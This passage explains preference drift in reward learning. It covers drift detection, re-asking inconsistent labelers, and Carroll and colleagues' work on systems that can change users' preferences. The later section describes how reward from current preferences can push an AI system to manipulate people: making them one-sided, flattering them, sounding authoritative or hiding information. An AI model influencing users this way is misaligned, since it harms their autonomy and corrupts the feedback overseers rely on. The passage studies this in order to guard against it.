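For example, a chatbot's developer may be optimising helpfulness and harmlessness when the person giving feedback starts ranking short answers first. If length explains the new ranking, the method adds brevity to the active objectives. This works only if the developer already measures length, because the method cannot identify unmeasured objectives.

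Shavarani and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on standard problems with 4, 10 or 20 possible objectives, of which the user cared about two. Each user gave nine rankings, with one preference change at the third. The change ranged from none to a complete swap between an objective that mattered and one that did not.

Discarding old rankings only after a sign of drift produced better final solutions than keeping everything. Average final utility was 0.893 with the separate tests and a shrinking list, and 0.871 without detection. Using only the latest ranking was consistently worst. Keeping everything apparently worked better during the run when preferences stayed the same, although its advantage shrank as the changes became more severe. In the tests that began with every objective active, the method had found both relevant objectives by the fourth ranking and was optimising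 four in total.

The rule in step 3 misses drift when both objectives stay active, as when someone's weight on helpfulness falls from 0.7 to 0.3. A developer could catch this by checking how well the old weight predicts new answers. Suppose the person now chooses C over both A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10, the probability of both answers is less than 1% at a weight of 0.7 and 67% at 0.3. A prior probability of 5% that the weight had fallen to 0.3 would therefore rise to about 83%.

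Rankings of five solutions can also cause false alarms. An irrelevant objective has a 1 in 60 chance of matching the person's order exactly, forwards or backwards. With 18 independent irrelevant objectives, there is a 26% chance that at least one does. If a false alarm leads the method to discard every earlier ranking, it loses feedback that is still valid. Shavarani and colleagues suggest keeping the earlier answers that agree with the new ones.

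The opposite mistake occurs when all five solutions do equally well on something the person cares about. Someone who values safety highly will rank five equally safe responses by other qualities, so safety will look irrelevant. Shavarani and colleagues deal with this by adding 1% random noise to any value that is the same in all five solutions. The noise improved results on two of their four families of problems. It made little difference on the other two, where the values were often so close to zero that 1% noise barely changed them.

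### Asking the person to reconsider

A developer can also show people their contradictory answers and let them decide whether to change them. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who weigh many details in each case. They did not try this in the kidney study, so their data cannot show how many answers people would change or whether the new answers would last.

Better consistency would not be enough to show that it worked. Consider the person with a weight of 0.5, who prefers B to A but, with β = 20, chooses B only 73% of the time. Asked twice, they contradict themselves 39% of the time. Suppose the developer shows them each contradiction and asks for a final answer:

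- If they just repeat their latest answer, the final label is right 73% of the time, no better than asking once.
- If they compare the responses afresh, with the same accuracy as before, the final label is right 82% of the time.

Both cases remove every contradiction, but only the second improves the labels. People may also try to guess which answer the developer wants. Someone who learns that they were inconsistent may feel pressure to prefer one response, even if they find the two about equally good. The form should therefore allow "equal" and "cannot compare", and not suggest that either earlier answer was the mistake.

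To test whether a revised preference is settled, the developer can repeat the question some days later without reminding the person of their earlier answers. If the new answers match the revised ones more often than the originals, the person has probably settled on a view. The developer can also ask people to reconsider some answers that they gave consistently. If they change those just as often, the request itself is causing the changes. When the question concerns advice, the developer can wait to ask until the person knows how the advice turned out, although the person may then be judging luck as well as the advice.

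Even accurate revisions can distort a reward model. In the example, raising B's share of the labels from 73% to 82% widens the gap between the two fitted scores from 1 to about 1.5. If the developer asks people to reconsider only their harmlessness answers, harmlessness gains weight even though nobody cares about it more than before. A developer who keeps both the original and revised answers can estimate how close each choice was.

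A cycle is harder to revise because someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X can remove the contradiction by reversing any one of the three answers. If they reverse the first one they see, the order of the questions will determine which response ranks highest. The consistent ranking would be useful for training, but it would not be evidence that the person had held those preferences all along.

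### Preferences that the system can change

In the cases so far, the person's preferences have changed for reasons outside the system's control. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the system's own actions can change those preferences. In their model, each action can affect both the outside world and the person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. A developer then has to choose whether to rely on the person's judgement from before the change or after it.

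Suppose someone has a weight of 0.5 on helpfulness, and one answer like A is enough to move it to 0.7. B is worth 0.60 to them at either weight, while A is worth 0.55 at first and 0.69 afterwards. Over two conversations, the totals depend on which preferences the developer uses:

| Preferences used | B twice | A twice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial ones | 1.20 | 1.10 | B |
| Those held in each conversation | 1.20 | 1.24 | A |
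| The final ones | 1.20 | 1.38 | A |

If training rewards a system for satisfying whatever preferences a person holds at the time, the system can earn more reward by changing those preferences. This can happen without the system aiming at it, because training makes any behaviour that raises the total reward more common. B is worth only 0.60 to an even-handed person, while people with strong priorities can get 0.69 from A or C. Training can therefore favour making people more one-sided, because they are then easier to satisfy. This comparison assumes that utilities before and after the change are on the same scale, which is debatable.

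Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to training on people's final preferences, because people judge a response after reading it. A response can get a higher rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Discounting old labels may make this worse over several rounds of training, because the newest labels come from the people who have used the system longest.

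Keeping the initial preferences is not safe either, because the person may have started with a view they would later regret, and the system would keep encouraging it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and note that collecting new labels may not end it, since the person may repeat the view the system has reinforced. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate life as one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

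They compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | What counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at each moment | The system can gain by changing them |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts reward | Preferences the person would have had without the system | No credit for helping people develop better ones, and influence is still possible |
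| Constrained real-time reward | Preferences at each moment, with no change to how they would naturally develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Less capable systems, and quick forms of influence remain |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | The system may be able to do nothing at all |

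Myopic reward works in the example because A loses to B if only one conversation counts. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, real-time reward will favour the change once the system plans far enough ahead. But planning ahead can also discourage influence. Clickbait gets a good reaction at first but then reduces users' trust in the recommender, and that loss appears only over a longer period.

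ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could reach:

expected reward of the policy under θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under θ, for every θ

Here θ is a possible state of mind. The developer chooses a passing policy that no other passing policy Pareto-dominates. Suppose the two possible weights are 0.5 and 0.7, and the choice is between always giving A and always giving B. If the person would get B without the system, A fails because it is worse than B at a weight of 0.5. If they would get D (0.5, 0.5) without the system, both A and B pass, and the developer may choose either, since B is better at 0.5 and A is better at 0.7. The rule's protection therefore depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means, which is hard to define for a chatbot that people already use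 every day.

Carroll and colleagues support these points with proofs and small invented examples in which everyone's possible preferences are known. They did not measure how much real systems change people. A developer could look for such effects by asking users and similar non-users the same questions over the same period. A difference between the groups would suggest influence but would not show whether it was unwelcome. People use tutoring and therapy chatbots partly to change, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical model can describe manipulation or a welcome change, depending on the situation it is meant to represent.
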